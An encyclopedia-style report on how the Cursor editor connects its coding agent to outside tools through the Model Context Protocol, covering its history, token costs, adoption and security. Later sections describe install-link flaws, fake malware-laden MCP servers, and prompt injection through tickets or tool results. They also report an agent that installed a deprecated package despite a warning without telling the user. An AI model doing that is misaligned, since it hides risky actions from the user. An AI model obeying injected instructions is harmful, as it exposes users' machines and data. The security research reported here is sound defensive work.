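# Cursor and the Model Context Protocol: connecting a coding agent to outside tools

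## How Cursor connects its agent to outside tools

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent, which is a language model in a program that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and call tools over many steps. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August 2026, as Moon reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

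On its own, Cursor's agent works with the files in the project folder. Much of what a programmer needs is stored elsewhere, such as bug reports in an issue tracker, designs in a drawing program, and error logs with a hosting company. Since January 2025, Cursor has been able to reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

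Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published MCP on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the problem as the need for a custom implementation for every new data source. Without a standard, developers may have to write up to M × N separate integrations to connect M applications to N services. With a standard, each application and each service implements it once, which makes about M + N pieces of work. For ten applications and fifty services, that is 60 instead of 500. The larger number is an upper bound, since nobody would build every pairing, and the smaller one holds only if everybody adopts the same standard.

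An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications, such as the ability to search a company's tickets. An MCP client is the application, here Cursor, that connects to such servers on a model's behalf. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it with ready-made servers for GitHub, Slack, Postgres and others, and with its Claude Desktop app as a client. The announcement named Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph, but not Cursor, as development-tool companies already working with MCP. Anthropic has since donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

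### The first releases: 0.45 and 0.46

Cursor's users asked for MCP before Cursor offered it. In the forum thread *Cursor as an MCP client*, they described running Claude Desktop beside the editor just to use its MCP servers. One was close to switching to Cline, a rival coding agent that already supported them. Staff first replied that they planned to add support, and later said they were testing it internally and could not guarantee a release.

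Cursor added support for MCP servers in version 0.45.6, as a reply in *Changelog for 0.45.6 version* confirms. That build is dated 30 January 2025 in oslook's list of official builds, *Cursor AI's Official Download Links*. The changelog entry for version 0.45 as a whole is dated 23 January, but Cursor mentions MCP there only in a later addition covering the point updates 0.45.1 to 0.45.11.

Users of the first version of Cursor's MCP support reported tools that appeared in the settings and vanished ten seconds later, and servers that they had to reset in every new window. There was no configuration file, so they had to add servers one at a time through a form. In the thread *MCP*, a user with more than 250 tools in Claude Desktop asked to paste in the existing configuration instead. Others wanted the option to run trusted tools without confirmation.

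Cursor met both requests in version 0.46, dated 19 February (Cursor, *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, 2025). A project could now have its own list of servers in a file named `.cursor/mcp.json`. With auto-run (this report's term for what Cursor then called "Yolo mode"), the agent could also call MCP tools without asking each time. DaleLJefferson (2025) noted on the forum that this setting seemed to be all or nothing, and patch 0.46.2 added an option to turn it off for MCP alone.

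The same release made the agent Cursor's default mode. Users had previously chosen between Chat, Composer and Agent. This change probably mattered as much for MCP as the release's two MCP features. An agent that carries out a task over many steps can read a ticket in an issue tracker, change the code and report back, whereas access to the tracker adds little to a chat window that answers questions.

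### One request, from configuration to result

Suppose a programmer types "implement ticket 123 from Linear", Linear being an issue tracker. Before that can work, Cursor has to know where the Linear server is. The programmer, or a colleague who set up the project, has written something like this in `.cursor/mcp.json`:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "linear": {
      "url": "${env:LINEAR_MCP_URL}",
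      "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer ${env:LINEAR_TOKEN}" }
    },
    "team-docs": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["${workspaceFolder}/tools/docs_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The format follows Cursor's documentation page, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, and the server names are invented. Cursor replaces each `${env:...}` with a value stored on the user's machine, so the team can share the file without sharing the access key. A second file in the same format, in the user's home folder, lists servers for all projects. Newer versions of Cursor can also write these settings from a web link and sign the user in through OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access to an account without sharing the password.

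The two entries show the two usual kinds of connection. `team-docs` is a local server, which Cursor starts as a program on the user's computer. The two exchange lines of text through the program's standard input and output (stdio). `linear` is a remote server, which runs on somebody else's machine and which Cursor reaches over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the messages mean the same on either route and only their delivery differs. Where the server runs still matters to the user, because a remote server receives what the client sends it, while a local server runs on the user's machine and can access whatever the user's account and any sandbox allow.

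How a connection begins depends on the version of the protocol. Until 2026, a client opened with a handshake called `initialize`. A remote server could reply with a session number, which the client had to repeat in every later request. This tied the client to the machine that had issued the number, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in its release-candidate post. The version of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it. A client may still request the server's capabilities first, using `server/discover`, but doesn't have to. Older clients and servers will remain in use for some time. Cursor's documentation, for example, still lists the earlier web transport, HTTP with server-sent events, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks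 as deprecated.

Cursor next sends the server a `tools/list` request to find out what it can do, and the server returns a definition of each tool. The most important parts of a definition are the tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema of the inputs. For example, Linear's server might define a tool named `get_issue`, with the description "Retrieve an issue by its number" and the number as its only input. The description is written for the model, which is not given the tool's code and so normally has little other information about what the tool does.

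The model then chooses a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on the context and the user's request, without the user naming one. Here the words "ticket" and "Linear" point clearly to `get_issue`. The model produces the tool's name and inputs for the client to send, rather than contacting Linear itself.

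The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients show the inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice if private data is about to leave the machine. By default, Cursor asks for approval before the agent uses an MCP tool, but the user has to click an arrow beside the tool's name to see the inputs. Auto-run removes some or all of these approval requests. Current versions apply the same run modes to MCP tools as to terminal commands. In Auto-review mode, for example, tools on the user's allowlist run immediately and an automatic classifier examines the rest.

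Once the programmer agrees, the client sends the call. Under the July 2026 version a complete request to a remote server looks like this, with the tool and its input again invented:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer (access key)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_issue

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
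  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_issue",
    "arguments": { "id": "123" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "example-editor", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lower half of the request is the message itself, in the JSON-RPC format that MCP uses on every route. The upper half repeats the method and the tool's name so that machines along the way can direct or block the request without reading the message. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request if its two halves don't match.

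The server looks up the ticket and returns its text. If the call fails, for example because no ticket has that number, the server returns an error message. The client should pass this message to the model, which can then correct the input and try again. If the server needs something else from the user, such as a confirmation, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

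Finally, the result enters the context window, the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The model then reads the ticket at each step, alongside the user's request and the project's code, and the agent can start work. Because the model receives all of this as text, hostile instructions in a ticket can mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. Very long results leave less room for everything else, so Cursor writes them to a file and lets the agent read the parts it needs, as Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery*, a post on Cursor's blog.

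### What many tools cost

Cursor, like other clients, used to put the full definition of every available tool into each prompt. These definitions took up space in the context window even when the agent called no tools, whereas results take up space only after a call.

If a user connects five servers with 20 tools each, and the average tool definition takes 150 tokens, the definitions fill 15,000 tokens of every prompt. An agent calls the model again after each step, so a 30-step task sends 450,000 tokens of definitions, though the agent may use only two or three of the tools. Model providers often charge less for text they have already processed. Under the July 2026 specification, servers should list their tools in a fixed order, partly to make this reuse possible. Reuse lowers the bill, but the definitions still take up the same amount of space in the context window.

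Real measurements are scarce. In *What do your attached MCP servers actually cost you in tokens*, reelwiselab, which described itself as an autonomous agent from a small software studio, reported about 3,200 tokens per turn for four servers. The figure came from logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reelwiselab wrongly assumed that it held for Cursor too. The figure gives only an order of magnitude for a client that loads everything.

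Cursor initially sent only the first 40 tools to the agent, according to documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Tools limited to 40 total*. Cost was one reason for the limit. Another, given in a reply in *Increase the MCP tool*, was that a model offered more tools would struggle to choose between them.

The limit could confuse users. The user who opened the first of these threads had connected GitHub, a database and Slack, in that order, and found that the agent could not see the last four Slack tools, although Cursor's settings listed them. They reappeared when the user switched off the GitHub server. Cursor later added a warning, and *MCP Server 40-Tool Limit in Cursor* describes a screenshot of it showing 50 tools enabled against a limit of 40. But users could not switch off single tools at that time, so for someone who wanted only GitHub's code search, all the other tools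 on GitHub's server still counted toward the limit.

Another suggestion, from a participant in the Slack thread, was to show the agent which sets of tools exist and let it load the contents of the ones it needs, though this takes an extra step. Cursor's 2026 solution is similar. According to Katz, the editor now copies the tool descriptions into files, with one folder for each server. The prompt contains little more than the tools' names and an instruction to look them up when a task calls for it. In the Linear example, the model finds the name `get_issue` in the prompt, opens the matching file, reads what the tool does and which inputs it takes, and then requests the call. Cursor considered a single searchable index of all tools but preferred folders, which keep a server's tools together so that the model can see them as a set. The files can also record a server's status. Previously, if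 a sign-in had expired, the server's tools disappeared from the agent's view. Now the agent can tell the user to sign in again.

In the example above, if each name takes ten tokens, the hundred names take 1,000 tokens and the three full definitions add 450, for a total of 1,450 instead of 15,000. The percentage saved across all of an agent's work is smaller, because code, conversation and tool results also use tokens. Cursor compared the old and new methods on different runs in an A/B test. In runs that called an MCP tool, the new method reduced total agent tokens by 46.9%. The reduction was statistically significant, but it varied widely with the number of MCP servers the user had installed.

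That is a large effect, but Cursor ran the test on its own product, and Katz gives neither the number of runs nor the spread of the results. The figure covers only runs in which the agent called an MCP tool. A model given only tool names may also call MCP tools on somewhat different occasions than one given full descriptions, so the two groups of runs may not be quite comparable. Most importantly, the test did not measure the quality of the agent's work. Katz suggests that a less cluttered context can improve the agent's answers, which is plausible, but it is equally conceivable that the agent sometimes overlooks a tool because its name is not descriptive enough. Katz reports no results on either point.

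Cursor's limit on the number of MCP tools no longer seems to serve a purpose. A user in *Regarding the quantity limit of MCP tools* reported running more than 80 tools without a warning. In July 2026, Cursor's command-line version lagged behind the editor and still sent every tool definition at the start of a session. A user in *CLI* found that it stopped with an error because the model's provider capped the number of tools. Staff later wrote in the same thread that the command-line version now loads definitions on demand, as the editor does.

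## Cursor's part in the spread of MCP

Cursor added MCP support two months after Anthropic published the protocol, shortly before interest in it rose sharply. Some people credit Cursor with that rise. It probably did bring MCP many early users, though neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have published how many. But it was not the first coding tool to support MCP, and it is much more doubtful that the protocol needed Cursor to become a standard, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all backed it within a few months.

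### Coding tools that had MCP before Cursor

Zed was the first code editor to support MCP. Soria Parra wrote the implementation about six weeks before the public release, the protocol's creators recalled in *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), an interview on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. Zed is open source, so anyone could have read the code at the time, although the protocol did not yet have its final name. Meanwhile, Spahr-Summers built support into Claude Desktop, as Soria Parra told Yoko Li of the investment firm a16z in *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (2025).

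In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Block and Apollo had already integrated MCP into their systems. It said only that Zed and three other coding-tool companies were "working with MCP", which could mean anything from a finished feature to a plan. Cursor's users were still asking for MCP on the forum, where one post, *Cursor Team Take note*, pasted in Anthropic's description of the protocol and received six likes. Zed and Cline both supported MCP before Cursor did.

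This late start is weak evidence of how important Cursor was, because the launch partners seem to have made little difference. *Why MCP Won*, a March 2025 post by Latent Space, ranks the reasons for the protocol's success and lists partners such as Zed, Sourcegraph and Replit separately, among the things that surprisingly had not contributed.

### What Cursor added in early 2025

Theodora Chu, MCP's product manager at Anthropic, credited Cursor with a large role in the protocol's spread in *MCP: Origins and Requests For Startups*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025. Anthropic's engineers took to MCP at a company hack week in November 2024 and started automating their work with it, but outsiders asked why anyone needed a new protocol when models could already call tools. According to Chu, such questions continued into early 2025, and "the next turning point" came when Cursor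 adopted MCP. Other coding tools followed, including VS Code, and programmers began to build servers for their own work. Chu described adoption by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as another, more recent turning point.

Chu was well placed to see where the interest came from, but gave no user numbers. In the talk, Chu was also imprecise about the order of events, listing Sourcegraph among the tools that followed Cursor although Anthropic had named it when MCP launched.

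Still, there are good reasons why one editor could have mattered so much. Until then the main client was Claude Desktop, and Latent Space thought that probably only a small percentage of AI engineers had even downloaded it. Cursor put MCP into a program that many of them already had open all day. Its users could also write servers, unlike most users of a chat application. In the Latent Space interview, the creators said that a simple server takes about half an hour to build and often 100 to 200 lines of code. They also described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which server authors wait for clients to support a feature and client developers wait for servers that need it. An editor for programmers helps with this problem because it is a client whose users can write servers. A server written for Cursor could also be used in other clients. Li built one for sending emails and used it in Cursor,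 Claude Desktop and Goose, Block's open-source agent.

Other accounts of these months don't match Chu's very well. Latent Space counted Cursor's support, along with that of Copilot and Cognition, as part of early excitement that then died down. It wrote that interest returned with the AI Engineer Summit of 26 and 27 February 2025, where Mahesh Murag of Anthropic gave a two-hour workshop on MCP. Posts about the workshop went viral, and the material drew almost 300,000 combined views in a week. Latent Space had helped to arrange the workshop, so it had a reason to remember it as important, but it denied that the workshop had caused the acceleration and wrote that it had only added to growth already under way. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, written about a year after the launch, mentions no slow start and calls adoption "immediate".

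Cursor's release history may explain part of the disagreement between Chu and Latent Space. The first release was unreliable, so it may have changed little. The more usable version 0.46 came out one week before the workshop. A rise in interest from late February therefore fits both accounts, and nobody can separate the two causes by their dates alone.

### The backing of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

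The rival explanation is that MCP became a standard when Anthropic's largest competitors accepted it. Before that, a company that wrote an MCP server was betting on a protocol from one AI developer. If OpenAI had promoted its own format, the company would have had to write its server twice or support only one of the two. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer on MCP's steering committee, told GitHub that the large platforms had already made their own attempts, such as function calling and plugin interfaces, without much traction. Cursor could show that programmers liked MCP, but it could not stop OpenAI from promoting a competing format. OpenAI removed that risk when it adopted MCP.

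David Nalley of Amazon Web Services made a similar point in a talk summarised by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP. Nalley thought MCP stood out more because the industry agreed on it than because of its ideas about calling tools. The large companies also had users whom a code editor would never reach.

The main events up to June 2025 were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
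| October 2024 | Soria Parra's implementation appears in Zed's public code |
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic publishes MCP, with Claude Desktop as a client |
| 30 January 2025 | Cursor adds MCP in version 0.45.6 |
| 19 February | Cursor 0.46 adds a configuration file and makes the agent the default |
| 26–27 February | Murag's workshop at the AI Engineer Summit |
| March | Latent Space calls MCP the "presumptive winner" among agent standards, before OpenAI's announcement |
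| 26 March | A new version of the specification adds sign-in through OAuth and a new transport for remote servers |
| By April | OpenAI and Google have announced support |
| Early June | Chu counts Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the adopters |
| 18 June | A further version corrects the rules for sign-in |

MCP was already spreading before OpenAI's announcement in March 2025, which suggests that the large companies did not start the growth. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 33,319 MCP-related projects on GitHub. To exclude toy projects, they kept only those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Of these, 1,163 were created in February 2025, 1,860 in March (up 60%) and 2,144 in April (up 15%). All of February's projects predate OpenAI's announcement, and so do some of March's. For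 the rest of 2025, when the large companies were also supporting MCP, the monthly number fell to between 1,190 and 1,800.

GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, suggest that the large companies sped up MCP's spread. In March, Latent Space projected that MCP would overtake OpenAPI, an older standard for describing web services, in stars in July. It did so by April, which Latent Space described as three months ahead of a conservative trendline. The projection is evidence that MCP was growing fast before OpenAI's announcement. Either a boost from OpenAI and Google or growth that was already accelerating could explain why MCP overtook OpenAPI early.

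So MCP was growing quickly before OpenAI backed it, which rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation but doesn't show that Cursor caused the growth. A server works with any client, and its creation date doesn't indicate which client its author had in mind. Cursor's releases and the workshop also fell within the same few weeks. Chidambaram and colleagues decline to infer causes even for the later growth in their data. The number of new projects measures what programmers build, and people may use very few of those projects. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025) found that the ten most popular of 2,874 servers had 45.7% of all the stars, and warned that stars don't measure downloads.

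Downloads of server packages are a somewhat closer measure of use. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute found that they rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Those two figures don't show when the turning point came. The best evidence would be the weekly number of people who called MCP tools in each client during February and March 2025. Cursor could perhaps supply its own numbers, since it later ran an experiment limited to agent runs that called an MCP tool.

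Cursor's influence on the spread of MCP depends partly on why OpenAI adopted the protocol. If OpenAI did so because programmers were already using MCP, then Cursor helped bring about the adoption that supposedly mattered more. If OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid the work of maintaining another format, it might have made the same choice without Cursor. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports an explanation from Soria Parra that is closer to the second, that people adopted MCP because writing the same integrations repeatedly was miserable. Programmers had that problem whether or not Cursor supported the protocol, and they could already use MCP in Zed and Cline. Cursor probably made MCP grow sooner, perhaps by weeks or months, but MCP would probably have spread without it. It is harder to imagine MCP becoming the common standard if OpenAI had promoted a competitor.

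GitHub writes that "no single company drove MCP's trajectory". GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of the companies in question, but it points to a development that has little to do with Cursor or OpenAI's announcement, which is that clients became able to sign in to remote servers through OAuth. Most early servers ran on the user's own machine, which made them awkward to install and hard for large companies to control. With remote sign-in, a company could run one server for all its staff. The first attempt at sign-in, in March 2025, was not ready for such use. Chu admitted in the June talk that Anthropic had got it wrong at first, and credited outside contributors with the correction.

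### MCP and Cursor since the end of 2025

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft depend on the protocol, which is a safer investment for them if a competitor does not control it. According to Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Block had each been talking to the Linux Foundation without knowing that the others were too. The Agentic AI Foundation also took in Goose and AGENTS.md, a file format for instructions to coding agents, and reported that it had 170 member organisations by April 2026.

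A second, larger wave of projects followed. Chidambaram and colleagues counted 1,918 new projects in January 2026 and 4,026 in March, and almost half of their collection dates from the first months of 2026. Cursor had supported MCP for a year by then, so its adoption is unlikely to explain the timing. The donation came shortly before this wave, as did the release of MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers show interactive interfaces. AI agents had also made servers much easier to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026.

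In April 2026, Soria Parra said that MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, were being downloaded more than 110 million times a month. Anthropic had reported 97 million during the protocol's first year. These figures don't count users, because OpenAI's kit for building agents and LangChain, a popular programming framework, both include MCP's library. Anyone who installs either of them downloads it too, perhaps without ever connecting a server. Automated systems add more downloads. A project with one programmer can produce 300 a month if it reinstalls its libraries for each of ten daily tests. The total is therefore good evidence that MCP has become a standard component of AI software, and some of it comes from OpenAI's choice to include the library.

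Other use of MCP never shows up in public statistics. Soria Parra told the same conference that companies mostly use it to connect to internal systems such as customer records and wikis. Uber, for example, reported that it has more than 60,000 agent runs a week and uses a central gateway to turn its internal services into MCP tools.

Cursor is now one of several large MCP clients. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, December 2025) names Claude Code and Cursor's agent as examples of agents that gain new abilities from MCP servers. Stein comes closest to measuring their relative importance, by looking for traces of AI tools in the first month of each server's code history. Of the 5,494 servers with such traces, 68.6% had traces of Claude, 9.2% of Cursor, 9.1% of GitHub Copilot and 6.0% of OpenAI's tools.

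These figures probably overstate the gap between Claude and Cursor. Stein could detect only labelled traces, such as a settings file or a co-author line in a commit, and tools differ in how often they leave them. The figures also cover the tools people use to write servers, and somebody may build a server with Claude Code but use it every day in Cursor. Most AI-assisted servers are recent, so the percentages are a poor guide to early 2025, when Claude Code was new and Cursor may well have had a much larger share.

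## One-click installation since Cursor 1.0

Four months after Cursor first supported MCP, adding a server still meant editing a configuration file. Cursor released version 1.0 on 4 June 2025, according to the copy of the release notes kept by Cursor Fan (2025), a fan site. In *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, the company announced that users could now set up a server with one click and sign in through OAuth where the server supports it. It also published a short list of official servers and offered developers an "Add to Cursor" button for their own documentation.

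### What an install link does

Some companies still document the older, manual method. In Salesforce's *Configure Cursor (Developer Mode)*, the user opens Cursor's settings, creates a new server, pastes a block of code over the contents of `mcp.json`, and replaces the placeholders with a server name and a key saved earlier. Following these instructions literally deletes any servers already listed in that file.

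An install link, which Cursor calls a deeplink, writes the entry for the user. It has this form:

```
cursor://anysphere.cursor-deeplink/mcp/install?name=<name>&config=<base64>
```

The first part makes the computer open Cursor. The `name` is the label the user will see, and `config` holds the same settings as an entry in `mcp.json`. For the earlier `team-docs` example, these would be the command `python` and the location of the script. The settings are in base64, which turns any data into plain characters that can go in a link. Any programmer can decode base64, since it is not encryption, but nobody can read it at a glance, so in practice users depend on Cursor to show them what a link contains.

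Proofpoint's *CursorJack*, a security firm's study of these links, describes what happens after the click. The table compares it with the older way.

| | By hand | With an install link |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open the settings and create a server | Click the link and let the browser open Cursor |
| Settings | Paste the code and fill in the placeholders | The link supplies them |
| Check | Read the file | Read a dialog with the server's name and parameters |
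| Approve | Save the file | Click "Install" |
| Access | Copy a key into the file | Sign in through OAuth, if the server supports it |

"One-click" installation takes closer to three clicks, plus the sign-in. This still saves users a lot of work, because they no longer have to understand the format of `mcp.json`. Some servers need more setup. For example, after installing Zscaler's server from Cursor's Marketplace, users still have to edit `mcp.json` to tell Cursor where their credentials are, according to Zscaler's *Cursor Marketplace*.

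When the user clicks "Install", Cursor adds the server to the file in the user's home folder, which covers all projects. If the server is local, Cursor also runs its command immediately and again every time the editor starts. The dialog warns that the server will execute commands with the user's own privileges, so the user is agreeing to run a program, much as they would with a downloaded installer.

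Cursor reviewed the servers on its own list, *MCP Tools*. In November 2025, the list had 13 servers, all from official providers. They included Linear and Atlassian for planning work, Figma for design, GitHub for code, Sentry for error reports, and Stripe and PayPal for payments. Other companies could submit their servers for review. Any developer could publish an "Add to Cursor" button without this review.

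That openness helped small projects but left users to judge servers that Cursor had never examined. On the day of the release, VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, published *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), which flagged nearly 8% of the MCP servers it examined on GitHub as possibly malicious. VirusTotal called the audit preliminary and added that well-meaning authors also publish code with critical vulnerabilities, so the figure is better read as a measure of suspicious projects than of attacks.

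### Use after the release

At MCP Night 2.0 in San Francisco on 7 August 2025, Eric Zakariasson of Cursor described how its users were adopting MCP. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, organised the event for 700 engineers, founders and researchers. According to Proser's *MCP Night 2.0 Demo Recap*, MCP gained significant momentum after one-click installation and OAuth made it easier to start. Usage then grew steadily, which Proser takes as a sign that people found the servers useful, particularly those that bring in information from outside.

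Easier installation plausibly increased use, but growth after Cursor 1.0 may have had other causes. OpenAI and Google had announced support for MCP that spring, and a corrected version of MCP's sign-in rules appeared two weeks after the release. Chidambaram and colleagues counted no rise in new MCP projects on GitHub that summer, which is consistent with the links making servers easier to install but not easier to write. A better test would compare how many users finished setting up the same server by file and by link.

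Easier installation may also have corrected an imbalance between MCP's builders and its users. Orosz and Nilsson surveyed 46 developers for their article on MCP, and the full report in their newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, includes the heading "More builders than users of MCP, and that can be an issue". A sample of 46 can't establish the ratio, but other evidence also suggests an imbalance. Ten servers had almost half of the GitHub stars in O'Reilly's count, and Soria Parra said that companies mostly use MCP for internal systems. Install links probably helped most with the few popular public servers, which many people set up separately. A team with an internal server can also put a link in its documentation, but it could already share the configuration file with the project's code.

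### Plugins and the Marketplace

In 2026, Cursor began to offer plugins, which can combine an MCP server with skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks. The *Customer.io plugin for Cursor and Grok bot*, for example, connects the agent to a company's marketing workspace and adds skills for working there. It also works in Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceX, which owns Cursor. Skills may have become more useful since Cursor stopped putting full tool descriptions into every prompt, because the agent can learn from them when to look up a tool.

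Users can get plugins from the Cursor Marketplace or from their own team. Zapier, whose service links thousands of applications, documents both routes. If a team has distributed the Zapier plugin, a member can ask the agent for something that needs Zapier and sign in when Cursor prompts them. Team distribution moves the decision to trust a server from each programmer to whoever manages the team's plugins, who has more reason to check it carefully.

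The Marketplace is separate from the store where Cursor users get ordinary editor extensions. In October 2026, an attacker placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that store. The extension was not an MCP server, and Cursor reported in *An update on our recent security incident* that the incident had not affected Marketplace plugins.

### The weaknesses of the approval dialog

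An install link can come from anyone, so the dialog has to give users enough information to refuse a bad one. Researchers found several ways the dialog failed to do this.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the first of these flaws on 1 August 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*, the dialog showed the command that a server would run but not its arguments, the text that follows the command and determines what it does. For `team-docs`, the user would have seen `python` but not the script it would run. Even a careful user could therefore approve a harmful command. An attacker still had to persuade the user to click the link and accept the installation. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

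GitHub scored this flaw 5.3 out of 10 (medium), while CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54133* lists a score of 9.6 (critical). The higher score comes from NIST, the agency that runs the database, whose ratings appear in AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-54133 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025). GitHub and NIST both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it can do. They largely agreed on the ease. Both judged that an attacker could act over the internet without an account on the machine, but needed the user to take part.

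GitHub and NIST disagreed about the harm. GitHub recorded a low risk to confidential data and none to the integrity or availability of the system, as if the flaw only left information out of a dialog. NIST rated all three risks high, presumably because the command that follows can read, change or delete whatever the user can. GitHub used a newer version of the scoring system, but that explains little of the gap, since its harm ratings would give only 4.3 under the version NIST used. GitHub also wrote in its description of the flaw that the full command would run, which is hard to reconcile with no risk to integrity. NIST's score is the better guide to what could happen to someone who clicked "Install", though neither score measures how many users would click.

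A second flaw, published on 4 November 2025, let a specially made link bypass Cursor's standard warning and conceal the command, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64106 Detail* (2025). The user again had to open the link and accept the server, but did so without seeing the correct dialog. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) gives the flaw a high score of 8.8. The last affected version is 1.7.28, which suggests that Cursor fixed the flaw in the next release.

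Proofpoint's finding, published in March 2026, concerned the design rather than a programming error. A link can give its server any name, even a well-known company's, and Cursor did not check whether the link came from that company. The dialog showed the same warning for a malicious server as for one from Cursor's own directory. The user had to click the link and approve the installation, and Proofpoint found no way to install a server silently in Cursor's default configuration. Cursor closed the report as out of scope.

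There is a case for Cursor's decision, since the dialog displayed the settings and Cursor worked as designed once the user agreed to them. But users can't judge a command without knowing what the genuine one looks like, and few will know that for a server they have never installed. Proofpoint also argues that coding agents have accustomed even experienced developers to approving prompts. It recommends verified publishers and signed servers, as in an app store, and limits on what an installed server can access. Verification would stop an attacker from impersonating a company, but not from publishing a harmful server under a new name. Access limits would reduce the damage in both cases, but would also hinder servers that need to read a user's files.

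Cursor had not fully solved the simpler problem of displaying the command either. *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (Utevsky, 2026) reported in July that the dialog in version 3.9.8 could still leave part of a long command out of view, and that Cursor had closed the reports as duplicates of earlier ones.

### Fake servers and abandoned ones

In late November 2026, the security firm Apiiro described a campaign that a better dialog would not have stopped, because the attackers didn't use install links. They published MCP servers on GitHub disguised as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. Users had to find a server, copy it to their machine and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). The Windows malware stole data and, when a user copied a cryptocurrency address,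 replaced it with one of the attackers' own.

In Apiiro's test, the malware started when the server did, before the agent's first tool call, so Cursor's approval for individual tools would have come too late. The attack required neither a flaw in the agent nor prompt injection.

The attackers put much of their effort into making their projects look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts, and a bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded code changes. One of the attackers' projects came first in 18 of 54 searches a developer might plausibly run on GitHub. Fake activity also makes stars and code changes weaker evidence of MCP's popularity. Projects like these could, for example, pass the filter that Chidambaram and colleagues used to exclude toy projects.

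The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, with the first payments in February. That figure does not measure victims' losses, and Apiiro did not say how many victims there were. Island's *AgentBaiting* counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects in an earlier, much larger campaign. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Those 800 appeared more than 600 times in public AI catalogues, so a catalogue listing does not prove that anyone has checked the server.

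The agent itself may now search for a new tool, which is the change Island's title refers to. An agent can choose badly even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by Glow Labs on transcripts of real coding sessions. In one example, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an older server from Anthropic that will get no more security updates, according to its archived project page. Glow Labs found the same pattern in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others, and with models from three companies.

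In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the old name from the model's training data; in the rest, the user had asked for it. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% is a share of those sessions, not the rate at which agents choose abandoned servers.

The abandoned packages it counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Automated systems probably made some of these downloads, but five of the packages are among the hundred most downloaded for MCP on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old servers. The worst could let a prompt injection turn permission to browse the web into the ability to run any command. Nobody has yet seen attackers exploit them. The maintainers, who archived the project in May 2025, replied that they would not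 fix it.

They did offer to consider a deprecation warning on npm, but a warning helps only if the agent acts on it. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow Labs suggests that the companies behind coding agents could block such packages or alert the user, although each company would protect only its own customers. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. Blocking looks more practical for Cursor, which could also have its agent check Cursor's reviewed list first. That list already included GitHub's official server in 2025.

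## Security failures and the dispute over giving agents more tools

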